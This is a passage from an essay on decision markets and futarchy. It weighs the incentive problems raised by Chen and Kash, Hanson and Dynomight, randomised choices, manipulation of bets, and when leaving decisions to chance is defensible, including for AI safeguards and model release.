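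Even without hidden information, an expert may profit by misleading a decision market. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to take part thinks solar's chance is only 1/3 and agrees with the forecast for wind. The market pays experts for improving the forecast of the option that the company chooses.

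If the expert is honest, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because they have not improved the wind forecast. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point. The company ends up with the worse investment because it can reward only forecasts it can check.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found a remedy. The company gives every option some chance of being chosen, and divides the expert's score by the chance of the option it chose. An option with a 5% chance therefore counts 20 times. The chance and the weight cancel out:

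chance of the option × (score ÷ chance of the option) = score.

The expert's expected score is then the same as if the company could check both forecasts. Suppose the company follows the better forecast 95% of the time. An honest expert expects to gain 2/9 of a point, or about 0.22, from correcting the solar forecast. An expert who also lies about wind expects the same gain from solar but a loss of 0.32 on wind, so lying now lowers the expert's expected score.

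Chen and colleagues proved that a scoring rule can give every expert a strict reason to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option can expect the same payments from the same reports, so honesty can't be strictly better for both. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that no scoring rule always rewards honesty when the decision maker always chooses the option with the best forecast.

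However, the payments become erratic. The honest expert earns nothing 95% of the time, because the company invests in wind. The other 5% of the time, the company invests in solar, and the expert gains about 13.3 points if solar fails or loses about 13.3 if it succeeds. The proof assumes that experts care only about their average earnings, but many people would refuse such a gamble. As the company chooses the unlikely option less often, the most it might have to pay grows without limit.

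Firms can apply the same weighting to their records. If the firm in the launch example sometimes launches in bad conditions, it can count each of those launches in inverse proportion to its chance. Over 1,000 opportunities, half of them in bad conditions, the average results would be:

| Chance of launching in bad conditions | Launches in bad conditions | Success rate without weighting | Success rate with weighting | Change in weighted rate from one extra success | Average loss on these launches |
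|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 79% | 50% | 10 points | $50 million |
| 10% | 50 | 75% | 50% | 1 point | $500 million |
| 50% | 250 | 60% | 50% | 0.2 points | $2.5 billion |

If the firm has only a 1% chance of launching a product it expects to fail, the weighted estimate is right on average but close to useless, because one lucky launch raises it from 50% to 60%. The firm can make the estimate more reliable only by launching more of the products it expects to fail.

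Chen and colleagues also suggest avoiding randomisation by asking a single expert to recommend an option instead of forecasting the outcome of each. For example, a company could pay the expert a share of its profit, so that both do best if the expert recommends the most profitable option. The company would then learn which option the expert prefers, but it wouldn't get a dependable forecast for the others.

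### Whether the flaw is fatal

Hanson accepts that prices can mislead, but attributes this to decisions made using information that appears after traders have set the price. In the launch example, the firm learns about the conditions after trading. If it told traders first, the price would be 80 cents in good conditions and 20 cents in bad ones, and both would be accurate. He recommends that people with inside information be allowed to trade and that organisations announce the timing of a decision just before making it. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he describes a case in which the bias would lead a company to keep a chief executive it should dismiss, but he considers such cases rare.

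He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes an organisation would otherwise adopt. This is much cheaper than randomly adopting bad proposals, but he acknowledges that it solves only half the problem. The firm would cancel a few launches in good conditions and learn what happens without them. It would still never launch in bad conditions, so the price of a successful launch would stay at 80 cents.

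Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision does not remove the bias. In one example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that way is heads. Whoever runs the market will flip the coin with the higher price and cancel bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect someone to find out which way it lands before the market closes. If B turns out to always land tails, its price will fall and they will get their money back.

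Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, revealing coin B's nature a day before the market closed. According to Dynomight's account, quoted by Hanson, traders bid B far above A until the reveal. Prices were right by the close, so Dynomight proposed a harder version in which, each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that someone reveals coin B's nature. Out of 1,000 such markets, about 500 would close before the reveal. B would be flipped in all of those and land heads in 295. In the other 500, B would be flipped only in the 295 where it always lands heads. That makes 590 heads in 795 flips, so B is worth about 74 cents right up to a surprise close.

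Hanson agreed that both versions produce badly biased prices. His solution is to hold a market just before each possible decision time, with three options: coin A, coin B, or waiting. This works if the organisation can divide its choice into such steps, but it needs enough traders for every round.

Dynomight also proved that no payment formula can make traders always bid their true beliefs if the organisation cancels bets whenever the price is too low. The launch example shows why. One trader may think that launches in bad conditions succeed 20% of the time, and another 60%. The first would then expect launches to succeed 50% of the time if they went ahead regardless of conditions, and the second 70%. But both will pay 80 cents for the contract because it never depends on a launch in bad conditions.

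*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes a more sweeping attack. It imagines a proposal for an enormous bronze bull in Times Square, which would do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe that a market would approve such a luxury only in a strong economy, they will expect higher welfare after approval. Suppose national welfare is 100 in good times and 80 in bad, the two are equally likely, and the bull lowers welfare by 2 points. If the market approves it 90% of the time in good times and 10% in bad, average welfare is 96 with the bull and 82 without it, so the bull appears to raise welfare by 14 points. Deciding 5% of cases by coin toss reduces this apparent gain only to 13.2 points.

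But this calculation assumes that approval depends on the economy. If the bull always looked better, the market would approve it in bad times too, and approval would provide no information about the economy. The bias lasts only if something makes the market reject the bull in bad times, such as information that other traders bring after someone has placed a bet. This is plausible when knowledge is widely scattered, which is also when a market is most useful. Hanson's short trading window would reduce the problem but could not ensure that everyone's information arrived at once.

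Organisations can avoid the bias by settling bets only in cases that a coin toss decides. The launch contract would then trade at 50 cents. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that this invites manipulation. Suppose a contractor wants to win a government contract, officials follow the market's prices 80% of the time, and bets settle only in a random 1% of cases. The contractor could risk nearly 160 times the contract's value on pushing up its own price and still expect to profit, because it would seldom have to pay. Honest traders would have little reason to bet against the contractor, since their money would usually be tied up in bets that never settled. An operator could reduce this problem by running many markets, settling one at random, and letting traders pledge the same money in all of them. The operator would still have to watch for traders who gain from the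 decision itself, a case that Chen and colleagues leave out of their proof.

There is little evidence from real organisations. Ford once ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features, with bets conditional on the company testing the feature. Features with low market prices did worse than traders had predicted. Traders may have assumed that Ford would test an odd idea only if it had some merit. But the company may also have cancelled some of those bets, which would make the results hard to interpret.

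The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often information arrives between the bet and the decision. Hanson thinks organisations can usually prevent this. Dynomight thinks they usually can't prevent it cheaply, but still wants more of these markets, provided people treat the prices as sceptically as other observational statistics. Dynomight's caution is justified for a firm that knows more than its traders and keeps its knowledge private.

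### When randomising is acceptable

Leaving a decision to chance is easiest to defend when the options seem about equally good, a mistake does little harm, and results arrive quickly. For example, a software company can randomly show each visitor one of two page designs. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest something similar for research funding, where nobody can judge an oracle's choice of project without a comparison. A funder could support both the recommended project and a random one, then score the oracle on how much better its choice turned out.

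Erasing forecasts less often spreads the extra incidents over a longer period, but the same amount of evidence still requires the same number of them. In the incident example, each year with an erased forecast and no safeguards leads to 10 extra incidents. Collecting 20 such years therefore leads to 200, whether the company erases 1 forecast in 10 or 1 in 100. This may be acceptable if an incident is a rude chatbot reply, but if it is help with a biological weapon, even one erased warning could be too many.

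Organisations can limit the harm from randomising by doing it only in borderline cases. A court could randomly release or detain defendants on whom its judges are evenly divided, though it would learn nothing about those whom every judge would jail. Organisations can also randomise only whether to take extra precautions. A hospital could extend treatment for a random subset of patients with an uncertain prognosis, if their families agreed, but withdrawing treatment at random would be indefensible. An AI developer could apply stricter safeguards to a random group of users and measure what the stricter safeguards prevent, but this would not show what would happen with no safeguards.

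For the most dangerous options, a promise to choose at random might not be believable. Suppose a board announced a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing a hazardous model without safeguards. If the draw selected release, the directors would presumably refuse, and they would be right to. Traders who expected the refusal would treat the chance as zero and would have no reason to forecast the result of such a release honestly.
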